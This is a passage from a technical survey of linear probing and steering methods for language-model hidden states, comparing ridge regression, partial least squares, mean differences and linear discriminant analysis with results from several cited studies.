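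Ridge multiplies component i's least-squares contribution to the predictions by s_i²/(s_i² + λ/n), a number between 0 and 1. The sum of these factors is the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of weights that the penalty leaves free. For three components with variances 100, 1 and 0.01 and λ/n = 1, the sum is 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.5, compared with 3 without a penalty.

### Why λ means nothing on its own

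The penalty's effect depends only on the size of λ/n relative to the variances. Doubling the number of examples at a fixed λ halves λ/n. Multiplying all hidden states by ten multiplies the variances by a hundred, so λ must also be a hundred times larger to have the same effect. Conventions for scaling λ also differ. *Ridge Regression* (2019), a theoretical paper, adds nλ to the matrix instead of λ, so its λ corresponds to λ/n here.

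Published penalties vary widely. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with about 7,200 training numbers, which makes λ/n about 0.000014. Yuchi and colleagues used λ = 1 with 8,000 numbers in one notation, for a λ/n of about 0.000125. The ridge probe that Emneby and colleagues selected for birth years had λ = 10,000 with 8,000 names, for a λ/n of 1.25. The variance along their least-squares direction was 0.02. A λ/n of 1.25 nearly removes components with variance that low, while 0.000014 would barely change them. If Zhu and colleagues' hidden states had a similar spread, their probes were practically least squares. However, their prompts varied only in the numbers and may have produced components with much lower variance.

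One remedy is to express the penalty relative to the size of the inputs. *PRISM* (2026), a method for calibrating language models that act as judges, sets λ to a multiple γ of the mean squared entry of its centred input matrix. For hidden states, one large component can distort this average. In Emneby and colleagues' data, one principal component has a variance of 25,570, which alone adds 6.2 to the mean over 4,096 coordinates, more than the variance along their ridge direction (3.83). The effective degrees of freedom depend on all the variances and are a better figure to report, together with n and any standardisation.

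### Choosing the penalty by prediction

Most papers choose λ by cross-validation, which fits the probe on part of the training data and scores it on the rest. Leaving out one example at a time sounds expensive, but ridge has a shortcut. With S = H(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀ, the error on example j when the fit omits it is

(y_j − ŷ_j) / (1 − S_jj),

where ŷ_j is the ordinary prediction from the full fit. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) shows that a single decomposition of H yields these errors for every λ. Gurnee and Tegmark chose their penalties this way, as did Barenholtz, who tried 29 values from 0.01 to 100,000.

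*Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023) notes that leave-one-out scores lead to the best λ in large samples unless the ratio of dimensions to examples approaches 1. A probe fitted to a few thousand examples in 4,096 dimensions is close to that ratio. Related rows are also a problem. If a number appears in five sentences, leaving out one keeps the other four in the fit, and the chosen penalty will be too small for unseen numbers. In a study of how language models encode diagnostic evidence, *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) kept everything derived from one scenario in the same fold when it tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000. For its main results, it fixed λ at 100 in advance so that differences between models could not come from differences in tuning.

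In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning λ improves probes for two-valued concepts such as sarcasm. Their probe is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and they choose λ separately for each model, layer and concept by accuracy on validation data. Across six models and six data sets, mean test accuracy at the best layer was 83.6% with a preset penalty and 86.6% with a tuned one. They also refitted the probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the examples, and measured the cosines between the resulting directions. The median over 18 combinations of model and data set was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. Directions fitted to independent samples would agree less, because any two of these fits share most of their examples.

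These results support tuning the penalty by validation for accuracy and reproducibility. They give little evidence about steering, which means adding the direction to hidden states to change the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues used the probe itself to calculate how far to push each hidden state, so their 100% success rate at reaching a target probe output was almost guaranteed. Their directions also changed the sentiment of generated text more strongly than a rival method's did, as judged by a language model, but the researchers did not compare the steering effects of different penalties.

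### Choosing the penalty by intervention

Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes for about a dozen values of λ on a logarithmic grid and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss, which measures how far the network's output after an intervention is from the correct output. They used the direction from Distributed Alignment Search, which is trained on interventions, as the reference for comparison.

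Emneby and colleagues first used a toy transformer with four layers and 64-dimensional hidden states. Earlier researchers had trained it on sequences generated by a process with three hidden states of its own. To predict the next symbol optimally, a network has to track the probability that the process is in each of its states, given the symbols so far. The probes were fitted to predict these three probabilities, which can be computed exactly, as can the correct output. Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on every sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so there was no sampling noise. They then shifted the network's hidden states towards 496 target sets of probabilities from three starting points and compared the network's predictions with the correct ones.

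The second network was Llama-2-7B, with the birth-year swaps described at the start. The hidden state came from the last token of the name, after layer 8, where interventions worked best. The losses are mean squared errors. For the toy transformer, whose target has more than one dimension, the angle is the larger of the two angles between planes.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to trained direction |
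|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | Intervention-trained | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Intervention-trained | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

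In the toy transformer, as with birth years, least squares predicts best on the fitted data and has practically no effect on the output. The intervention-trained direction in Llama-2 has the largest effect on the output but predicts worst, with an R² of about 0.31. The ridge probe falls between them in both prediction and effect on the output.

As λ grew, the ridge direction in Llama-2 turned steadily towards the trained direction and then away from it, and the intervention loss was lowest at an intermediate λ. Chance covariance in high-variance components could explain the turn away. For the component with variance 25,570, the typical size of this chance covariance is √25,570/√8,000, or about 1.8. The covariance of birth year with the coordinate along the ridge direction cannot exceed √3.83, or 1.96. With a very large penalty, the noise from that one component could therefore be similar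 in size to the signal.

Other measurements confirm that the least-squares weights lie mostly on components the network does not use. In Llama-2, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. The 100 components with the largest least-squares weights held 35% of the total squared weight, and even a search trained on interventions found no combination of them that gave an effective direction. In the toy transformer, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the squared weight. A variance that small may be mostly rounding error, and software that discards such components would return a different least-squares probe. This makes the toy result weaker evidence about sampled hidden states than the Llama-2 result.

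Cross-validation would probably have chosen different penalties. For Llama-2, Emneby and colleagues refitted the probes on 6,400 names. The least-squares probe had an error of 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on the other 1,600, while the ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28. The held-out errors show that least squares overfits, but they don't show that λ = 10,000 is the best penalty. If the best possible linear rule has error σ², the training error of least squares should in theory be near σ²(1 − d/n) and its held-out error near σ²/(1 − d/n). With d/n = 0.64, both observed errors imply that σ² is about 0.14, half the held-out error of the ridge probe. Since the ridge probe's two errors are nearly equal, almost all of its excess error comes from shrinkage, not overfitting. A smaller λ would therefore very likely predict better. Emneby and colleagues don't report how well interventions work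 with the probe that predicts best.

In the toy transformer, the two criteria conflict. On held-out sequences, least squares had an error of 0.00043 and the ridge probe had an error of 0.0049, so choosing by validation error would select the least-squares probe, which has no effect.

Emneby and colleagues state several limits. They tested one language model, and even the best ridge direction only halved the intervention loss. Their theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes are classifiers. The theory explains why least squares tends to go wrong but does not prove that ridge finds the direction a network uses. The variance along the direction cannot replace the intervention test for choosing λ, because it keeps rising as λ increases.

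### Does the penalty spoil a steering direction?

By contrast, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, argue that ridge is better kept for prediction because its penalty may "shrink or rotate" the fitted vector. They trained a transformer to compress a molecule's text notation into a 256-entry vector and to reconstruct the molecule from it. They then used ordinary least squares to fit linear probes for computed properties such as polar surface area, moved the vectors of 50 molecules along each probe's weights, and decoded the results. Six properties changed steadily in the intended direction.

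Shrinking the probe is harmless for steering, since one rescales the direction anyway. But the ridge penalty also rotates the probe, and the formula for w_i shows that this rotation is away from low-variance components and towards the direction of covariance with the target. Elabid and colleagues steered only with least-squares directions, so they did not test whether the rotation helps or hurts steering.

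They did compare predictions, and the mean R² rose from 0.707 with least squares to 0.741 with ridge. The penalty can hardly explain this increase. With 635,522 training molecules and 256 weights, overfitting increases the squared error of least squares by only about d/n, or 0.0004, of the variance that a linear rule leaves unexplained, and no penalty can remove more error than that. The two sets of fits must differ in some other way.

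The ratio of examples to dimensions also explains why least squares worked for them. They had about 2,500 molecules per dimension, compared with two names per dimension in the birth-year experiment. When they refitted their probes on resampled data, the median cosine between the new and original directions was close to 1 for nearly all properties. Even λ = 1,000, the largest value on their grid, gives a λ/n of only 0.0016 on standardised inputs, so ridge and least squares should give almost the same direction unless some components have extremely low variance. Their experiment shows that least-squares directions can steer when data are plentiful, but not that they steer better than ridge directions. In the only direct comparison, by Emneby and colleagues, ridge did better in both networks.

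However, Zhu and colleagues steered successfully with a very small penalty. They took the weights of their λ = 0.1 probes for the model's answer, scaled them to length one, and added twice that vector to the hidden states of Mistral-7B at layers 14 to 19. The answer to a four-digit addition became larger in 73% of cases. This is a weaker test than the birth-year swap, since any larger answer counted as a success. Each push also had a fixed length of 2, whereas a swap between two people along a direction with a variance of 0.02 typically moves the hidden state by only about 0.2. A least-squares direction that does nothing in a swap might still have an effect when the push is ten times as long. Emneby and colleagues kept to values that occur naturally because larger changes can activate pathways the network does not normally use.

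### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) limits the influence of quiet components without a penalty. It builds the probe from a few directions, each chosen for its covariance with the target:

1. Take the direction of covariance with the target, w₁ ∝ Hᵀy, and project the hidden states onto it.
2. Remove from the hidden states everything that this projection predicts linearly.
3. Find the direction of covariance between the remainder and the target, and repeat until there are k directions.
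4. Predict y from the k projections by least squares.

The first partial least squares (PLS) direction is the one ridge approaches at very large λ. *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* (2010) points out that an established index of political slant, which weights phrases by their covariance with a speaker's ideology, is this first PLS direction. With enough directions, PLS gives the least squares fit. The number of directions, k, therefore controls regularisation much as λ does, except that a smaller k means stronger regularisation. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a regression with more dimensions than examples needs either a penalty or a dimension reduction such as PLS.

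Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, introduced partial least squares (PLS) to this line of work. For each of six properties, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places and asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?". Each hidden state had 5,120 entries, far more than the number of examples. They used PLS to predict the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. Seven PLS directions predicted the birth year with an R² of 0.91. For the other properties, R² was at least 0.79, except for elevation, where it was 0.43. Across the models they tested, two to six directions were generally enough to reach 95% of the highest R².

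They then added multiples of single PLS directions to the hidden states of 100 new people or places and measured the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the number in the model's answer. The correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.55 for longitude and 0.88 for elevation, which the probe had predicted least accurately. Predictive accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the effect of an edit.

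The direction with the most covariance was not always the best for steering. For Popper, edits along the first birth-year direction had a rank correlation with the answer of 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the fifth and 0.39 for the sixth. Many edits also changed other properties. Birth-year edits shifted death-year answers with a correlation of 0.68, which is partly reasonable because lifespans are limited. In Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may represent different quantities partly on a common scale from small to large. A PLS or ridge direction for birth year could then be mostly a direction for "larger number", and intervening on birth year alone would not reveal this.

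### When to use ridge, and signs that it has failed

Ridge is a good default for predicting a quantity from hidden states, especially with fewer than perhaps ten examples per dimension. With far more examples than dimensions, it makes little difference. For prediction, λ should be chosen by cross-validation, with related rows kept in the same fold. For an intervention, it makes more sense to choose λ by the effect of interventions on one set of prompts and report the effect on another. Describing where the hidden states lie still requires Haufe and colleagues' conversion of w to Σw. In principal-component coordinates, this gives c_i · s_i²/(s_i² + λ/n), which is the covariance with the target, reduced most in the low-variance components.

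If the penalty is too small, R² will be much higher on the training data than on held-out data, as with the least-squares birth-year probe (0.95 against 0.62). Probes fitted to two separate halves of the data will also have directions with a low cosine between them. Plotting the held-out R² and the angle to a reference direction against λ can show whether the data determine the direction. If the direction turns by tens of degrees while R² barely changes, they do not, and any claim that relies on the direction needs other evidence.

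If the penalty is too large, training and held-out R² are both low and nearly equal. The predictions cluster around the mean, so a regression of the true values on the predicted ones has a slope well above 1. The probe's direction may also tilt towards the highest-variance principal components. If the selected λ is the smallest or largest value tried, the grid was too narrow.

The least-squares probe in the toy transformer was accurate on new sequences, so none of the checks on prediction would have revealed the problem with it. Checking its variance, which was tiny, would have revealed the problem, as would a single round of interventions.

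## Mean differences and linear discriminant analysis

Regression can use a numeric target directly, but the mean-difference method and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) compare groups of examples, so anyone applying them to birth years or magnitudes must first divide the range into groups. Both methods came to language models from work on two-valued properties, such as whether a statement is true, which already divide the examples into groups.

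### Cutting a quantity into groups

The simplest way to divide the values into two groups is a median split, which labels the upper half "high" and the lower half "low". It discards all differences within each half, so someone born a year before the median gets the same label as someone born a century before it. For two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.4, *Checking assumptions*, a paper on statistics in health research, compares the loss of statistical power to discarding 36% of the data.

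The working model h = μ + a·y + ε leads to the same figure for hidden states. If someone estimates the encoding direction a from two groups, the variance of the error is proportional to

(1/n_high + 1/n_low) / (ȳ_high − ȳ_low)²,

where n_high and n_low are the group sizes and ȳ_high and ȳ_low are the average values of the quantity. Moving the groups apart makes them smaller but also increases the gap between their averages. The table shows how efficiently different groupings use the data, assuming that the noise does not depend on y. The covariance of the hidden states with the ungrouped y counts as 100%.

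| Grouping | Share of examples used | Efficiency, normally distributed y | Efficiency, uniformly distributed y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median split | 100% | 64% | 75% |
| Top and bottom thirds | 67% | 79% | 89% |
| Top and bottom quarters | 50% | 81% | 84% |
| Four equal groups, weighted by their average y | 100% | 86% | 94% |

Dropping the middle half of the examples therefore gives a better estimate than splitting all of them at the median. But extreme groups can be unusual in other ways. *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples* raises this problem for a personality trait, where people with very low scores may not resemble the general population. Similarly, the smallest numbers are also the shortest and the most frequent in text. Without the middle of the range, one also can't check whether the hidden states shift steadily from one end to the other.

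Using only two groups can also hide a pattern that is not monotone. If one component of the hidden state rises until the quantity reaches its median and then falls symmetrically, its average is the same in both halves, so the mean difference in that component is zero. Four or more groups would reveal this pattern, and faster oscillations need finer groups. Cacioli cites evidence that models from different families represent numbers with sinusoidal patterns. A wave that repeats every ten numbers averages out over groups of ten consecutive numbers, while averaging over groups of two keeps about 95% of its amplitude.

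Finer groups have fewer examples each, so their averages are noisier. They also lose the order of the quantity, because "1920s", "1930s" and "1940s" become unordered categories. One way to restore the order is to weight each group by its average value, as in the last row of the table.

The cut should not depend on the results. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a split at the median or another percentile fixed in advance introduces no bias, but different cutpoints can give different results. Choosing the cut with the best probe score is a form of fitting, so it needs separate validation data, as choosing a layer does. An advantage of percentile cuts over regression is that they produce the same groups for a number and its logarithm, so the choice of scale doesn't matter.

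### The mean difference

The mean-difference direction is

v = h̄_high − h̄_low,

the average hidden state of the high group minus that of the low group. Under the working model this equals

v = (ȳ_high − ȳ_low)·a + (ε̄_high − ε̄_low).

If the nuisance variation has the same average in both groups, the second term shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and v points along the encoding direction no matter where the cut is. Dividing v by ȳ_high − ȳ_low gives the shift in the hidden state per unit of the quantity.

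For a two-valued target, the mean difference v is proportional to the covariance of the hidden states with the label. It is therefore also the first partial least squares direction and the direction that ridge regression approaches as the penalty grows. Computing v requires no penalty, iterative fitting or matrix inverse.

This makes v usable with fewer examples than dimensions, though not with arbitrarily few. The expected squared length of the second term is the total within-group variance multiplied by (1/n_high + 1/n_low). If this variance is 100 times the squared length of the true difference, v will typically be about 55° from the true direction with 100 examples per group, 24° with 1,000, and 8° with 10,000.

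The error is largest along the directions with the most variance, so a mean difference may point largely along a single outlying component, such as the one with a variance of 25,570 in the birth-year data. The same can happen with a very large ridge penalty. A useful check is the share of v's squared length that lies along the few highest-variance components.

The vector v gives only a direction, so predicting the quantity takes another step. For two-valued concepts, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps v as the weight vector and fits the constant term by logistic regression. For a number, one can use the training set to fit a straight line that predicts y from the projection vᵀh.

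The predictions are often poor because v is computed without regard to the nuisance variation that projects onto it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how well projections onto v separate true from false answers and positive from negative reviews in three language models. Their score is the probability that a random example with the property projects higher than a random example without it, so chance is 0.5. The score ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 for v and from 0.96 to 0.98 for the best direction that also used the covariance.

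### Other properties that differ between the groups

A more serious failure occurs when the groups differ in something besides the quantity. If a second property q shifts the hidden states by b per unit, the mean difference becomes

v = (ȳ_high − ȳ_low)·a + (q̄_high − q̄_low)·b,

and more data will not remove the second term. For written numbers, q could be the digit count or the frequency in training text, for which Cacioli used matched controls. For birth years it could be the year of death. Regression on y alone has the same weakness, but there the remedy is to add q as a second variable. With a mean difference, one has to balance the groups. To remove the digit count, for example, one can split the three-digit numbers at their own median, do the same for each other length, and average the resulting differences.

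The way labels are produced can also cause an imbalance. In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker asked models trivia questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and compared questions on which no sampled answer was correct with questions on which at least one was. The models declined to answer most questions, and these refusals made up 68 to 92% of the first group. The mean difference therefore mainly separated questions the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly, so it was not a clean direction for missing knowledge.

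### Linear discriminant analysis

LDA corrects the mean difference for the variation inside the groups:

w = Σ_W⁻¹(h̄_high − h̄_low).

Here Σ_W is the pooled within-group covariance, computed after subtracting from each hidden state the average of its own group. This w maximises the ratio of the squared gap between the group averages to the within-group variance, both measured along w. *The Geometry of Truth* describes the method geometrically as stretching and squeezing the space until the within-group variance is 1 in every direction, then taking the ordinary mean difference there. If the within-group variance is already equal in all directions, linear discriminant analysis and the mean difference give the same direction, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

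When y is numeric, it still varies within each group. A median split of birth years, for example, leaves decades of variation in each half. Under the working model, this variation adds a term c·aaᵀ to Σ_W, where c is the average variance of y within the groups. The extra term changes the length of Σ_W⁻¹a but not its direction, so w still points along Σ_ε⁻¹a, the best readout direction.

Two-group LDA gives the same direction as ordinary least squares fitted to the group labels. To see why, let p be the share of examples in the high group. The total covariance Σ is then Σ_W + p(1−p)vvᵀ, and multiplying it by w gives an identity that Sadeghi and Becker use:

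Σw = (1 + p(1−p)·vᵀΣ_W⁻¹v)·v.

The bracket is a single number, so w is proportional to Σ⁻¹v. Least squares gives the same direction because it multiplies Σ⁻¹ by the covariance of the hidden states with the label, which is p(1−p)v. The identity also shows that Haufe and colleagues' conversion from readout weights to an encoding direction turns the LDA direction back into the mean difference. *The Geometry of Truth* proves that logistic regression also gives the LDA direction if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance.

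For a numeric quantity, two-group LDA amounts to least squares on a target that records only which group each value falls in, so there is little reason to use it when the original values are available. LDA with many groups is more useful.

With K groups, LDA looks for directions w that maximise

(wᵀS_B w) / (wᵀΣ_W w), where S_B = Σ_k (n_k/n)(h̄_k − h̄)(h̄_k − h̄)ᵀ.

S_B is the covariance of the group averages h̄_k around the overall average h̄, weighted by group size. The solutions come from the eigenvalue problem S_B w = ρΣ_W w, where ρ is the ratio achieved along w. At most K − 1 solutions have ρ above zero, because K points around their common average span at most K − 1 dimensions. For example, grouping by ten decades of birth gives up to nine directions. If the true group averages lie on a straight line, only the first direction reflects the quantity, and the others contain sampling noise.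 Several directions can reflect the quantity if the averages follow a curve.

LDA does not use the order of the groups, so shuffling the names of the decades among the groups leaves S_B and Σ_W unchanged. This doesn't matter for categories without an order, such as grammatical tense, for which *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) uses LDA directions. But LDA can separate 26 numbers as well as it separates 26 colours, so a high ρ is not evidence that the hidden states encode magnitude.

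LDA also allows a stronger test of whether the hidden states encode the order of the groups. A regression probe is fitted to put the groups in order, so their order along its direction is weak evidence. LDA is fitted without using that order. If ten groups had no ordered structure, their averages would fall in ascending or descending order along the first LDA direction with a probability of 2/10!, or about one in 1.8 million. An ordered result can still come from another property that grows with the quantity, such as digit count.

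### More dimensions than examples

LDA needs the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix Σ_W, which doesn't exist in most probing experiments. Subtracting K group averages from n hidden states leaves at most n − K independent vectors. For example, 26 numbers in five sentences each give 130 hidden states, and so at most 104 independent vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In every direction orthogonal to these vectors, the measured within-group variance is zero, and LDA would have to divide by zero.

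When n is only slightly larger than d, the covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse depends mostly on the smallest measured variances, which are the least reliable. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) describes how inversion magnifies estimation errors even for a 300 × 300 covariance matrix.

The usual repair is shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

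Σ̂ = (1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI.

Here τ is the average within-group variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix and γ lies between 0 and 1. Any γ above zero makes Σ̂ invertible. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) writes the regularized direction as (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹v, which is the same direction when γ = λ/(λ + τ). At γ = 1 this is the direction of the mean difference, and lowering γ strengthens the covariance correction.

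For two groups, a ridge probe fitted to the group labels with penalty λ_ridge has the same direction as shrinkage LDA with λ = λ_ridge/n, because the difference between Σ and Σ_W, p(1−p)vvᵀ, again affects only the length of the result. The mean difference, LDA and ridge regression on a two-valued target therefore form a single family with one adjustable number, λ.

Sadeghi and Becker show that when Σ_W has no inverse, the small-λ end of the family is the part of v perpendicular to every within-group deviation in the training set, rather than LDA. All training examples in a group have the same projection onto this direction, so the groups look perfectly separated. This would also happen with random labels, so a perfect training score at very small λ is not evidence that the probe works.

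Several recent studies choose γ with the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which estimates from the data how much shrinkage brings the covariance matrix closest to the true one. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) uses it as a baseline for classifying text embeddings from language models into up to 150 classes, with very few examples per class. The paper computes one pooled covariance for all classes and notes that some software instead shrinks each class's covariance separately, which fails with two examples per class. Two examples deviate from their average by opposite vectors, so the formula estimates zero sampling variation and applies no shrinkage where it is most needed. The same problem can arise when numbers are grouped so finely that some classes have only two examples, so it helps to check which version the software uses.

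*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) applies LDA to arithmetic in hidden states, with 51 quantities for addition and 57 for multiplication. It first finds the directions along which the value means vary most, then runs LDA only within that subspace, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage if there are fewer than ten examples per dimension. Restricting LDA to the subspace makes the covariance matrix much smaller, but it also removes directions in which the value means do not differ, and these can still help a probe to cancel noise. With just two groups, the subspace would have one dimension, and the procedure would return the mean difference. The paper also runs LDA in the full space with another kind of shrinkage and compares the leading directions, which can show whether the first step affected the result.

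Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage selects γ to make the covariance estimate accurate, so this γ may not give the most accurate predictions or the most effective interventions.

### Mean differences in interventions

Much of the current use of mean differences goes back to *The Geometry of Truth*, where Marks and Tegmark argued against using logistic regression to find feature directions. Like other readout methods, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to avoid interference from unrelated properties. An unrelated property has the same average among true and false statements, so it cancels out of the mean difference.

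Marks and Tegmark used both the plain mean difference and the mean difference multiplied by Σ_W⁻¹, which is LDA. They used LDA only when the test statements came from the same data set as the training statements, because the covariance may differ in other data sets. For new data sets and for interventions, they used the plain mean difference.

In the interventions, each prompt to LLaMA-2 gave two Spanish–English translations labelled true or false, followed by a third to label. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement if the statement was false, and subtracted the direction if the statement was true. They computed the directions from other kinds of statements. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. Each cell gives the score for the mean difference,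 then for logistic regression.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| The same, plus negated statements | 0.85 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
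| The same, plus "x is smaller than y" | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons that used true and false statements. The gap was wide in the smaller model and narrow in the larger one. Adding negated statements was meant to separate truth from the close association of a city with its country, since a false "not" sentence pairs a city with its own country. This improved the mean difference in both directions in the 13B model, but adding "smaller than" statements made the mean difference much worse.

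The direction in the last row came from text whose final token was either the most likely or the 100th most likely, with no labels for truth. It still turned false into true nearly as well as the directions from true and false statements. This may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the translations used for testing. A successful intervention therefore doesn't establish that its direction represents truth, since the direction may represent a correlated property instead.

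The comparison with logistic regression also has a flaw. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's output from its average on false statements to its average on true ones. For the mean difference, the added vector is as long as the distance between the mean hidden states of the two groups. For a probe at an angle θ to the mean difference, it is only cos θ times that length. Some of the weakness of logistic regression may come from this shorter vector.

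Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) included LDA in a similar test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then reflected the hidden states through their average along each direction. Reflection along the mean difference changed the outputs much more than reflection along the LDA or logistic-regression direction, although the effects were fairly small in the middle layers. Here too the size of the shift varies, because a reflection moves each hidden state by twice its deviation from the average along the direction. The shifts are therefore small along a direction with little variance.

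EleutherAI's *diff in means* gives a theoretical reason to prefer v when one does not know how the network uses a concept. It assumes that later layers apply an unknown linear rule, with weights β, that predicts the labels better than a constant would. Then βᵀv must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the rule's average output would be no higher for the high group than for the low group, and a constant would do at least as well under any of the usual loss functions. Adding v to a hidden state therefore always raises the rule's output. Adding any other direction would lower the output of some rule that satisfies the assumption.

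The guarantee holds even if the network uses a slightly different concept from the one in the labels. But it covers only linear rules and two groups, and it fixes only the sign of the change, whose size can be arbitrarily small. A direction closer to the β that a particular network uses will work better for that network.

### Boundaries, shifts and the directions between them

LDA gives the direction n perpendicular to the boundary between two groups, and the mean difference gives the direction t of the shift from one group to the other. Schouten and Bloem tried to find both directions without labels, using matched pairs such as a statement and its negation. In the ideal case, the differences between the two hidden states in each pair vary only along t, and the sums of the two do not vary along n. So they searched for t as the direction along which the variance of the differences is largest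 relative to that of the original hidden states, and for n as the direction along which the variance of the sums is smallest.

Both searches return the same vector. Along any direction, the variance of the sums is the two members' variances added together plus twice their covariance, and the variance of the differences is the same total minus twice the covariance. The direction that minimises one maximises the other. A version based on ratios has the same problem. Schouten and Bloem acknowledge that their method therefore forces n and t to be equal. With labels, n and t can be estimated separately, t by averaging the labelled differences and n by LDA.

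The method's eigenvalues can still help check whether a data set isolates one property. On a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The first direction corresponded to whether an answer described a good or bad event, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. A labelled mean difference would cancel the first property only if answers describing good and bad events were correct equally often.

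Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe adding a probe's weights to a hidden state as a type mismatch, because a probe maps hidden states to numbers, whereas a mean difference is a displacement between hidden states. They derive a way to steer with a probe at the last hidden state, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. They add the probe's weights to the probability-weighted average of the tokens' output vectors, then find the hidden state that produces this new average. They prove that among all hidden states with the same probe output, this one changes the model's predictions least. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" towards "maintains", ordinary addition gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, but their method did not. For small steps, the method multiplies the probe's weights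 by the inverse covariance of the output vectors. It applies directly only to the last hidden state, while most numeric probes use middle layers.

In middle layers, Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range of directions from near-LDA to the mean difference. They computed (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹v for 13 values of λ between 0.001τ and 1,000τ, and also tested the mean difference itself. They had to express λ in units of τ because τ was about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. To avoid the problem of unequal pushes, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

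The table lists the values of λ that gave results within one standard error of the best. The last two columns show the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. In the main experiment, the texts used to fit the direction had a different form from the steering prompts, while in the matched experiment they had the same form.

| Concept | Model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ, main | Effect at λ = τ, matched |
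|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | LLaMA-3.1-8B | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truth | Qwen3.5-9B | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truth | Gemma-3-12B | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, with either kind of text, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. Repeating the main experiment at ten depths gave the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Much of this pattern can be explained if the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, because the effect then depends on the cosine between the push and the mean difference. The directions at the LDA end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46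 with the mean difference. The limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong along them as along the mean difference, which is too small an increase to make up for the low cosines.

It is less certain whether any other direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27 to 56% more effect than the mean difference on new data in the main experiment. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truth in Gemma, an intermediate direction had a much larger effect than the mean difference with matched texts, mainly because the mean difference had become much weaker.

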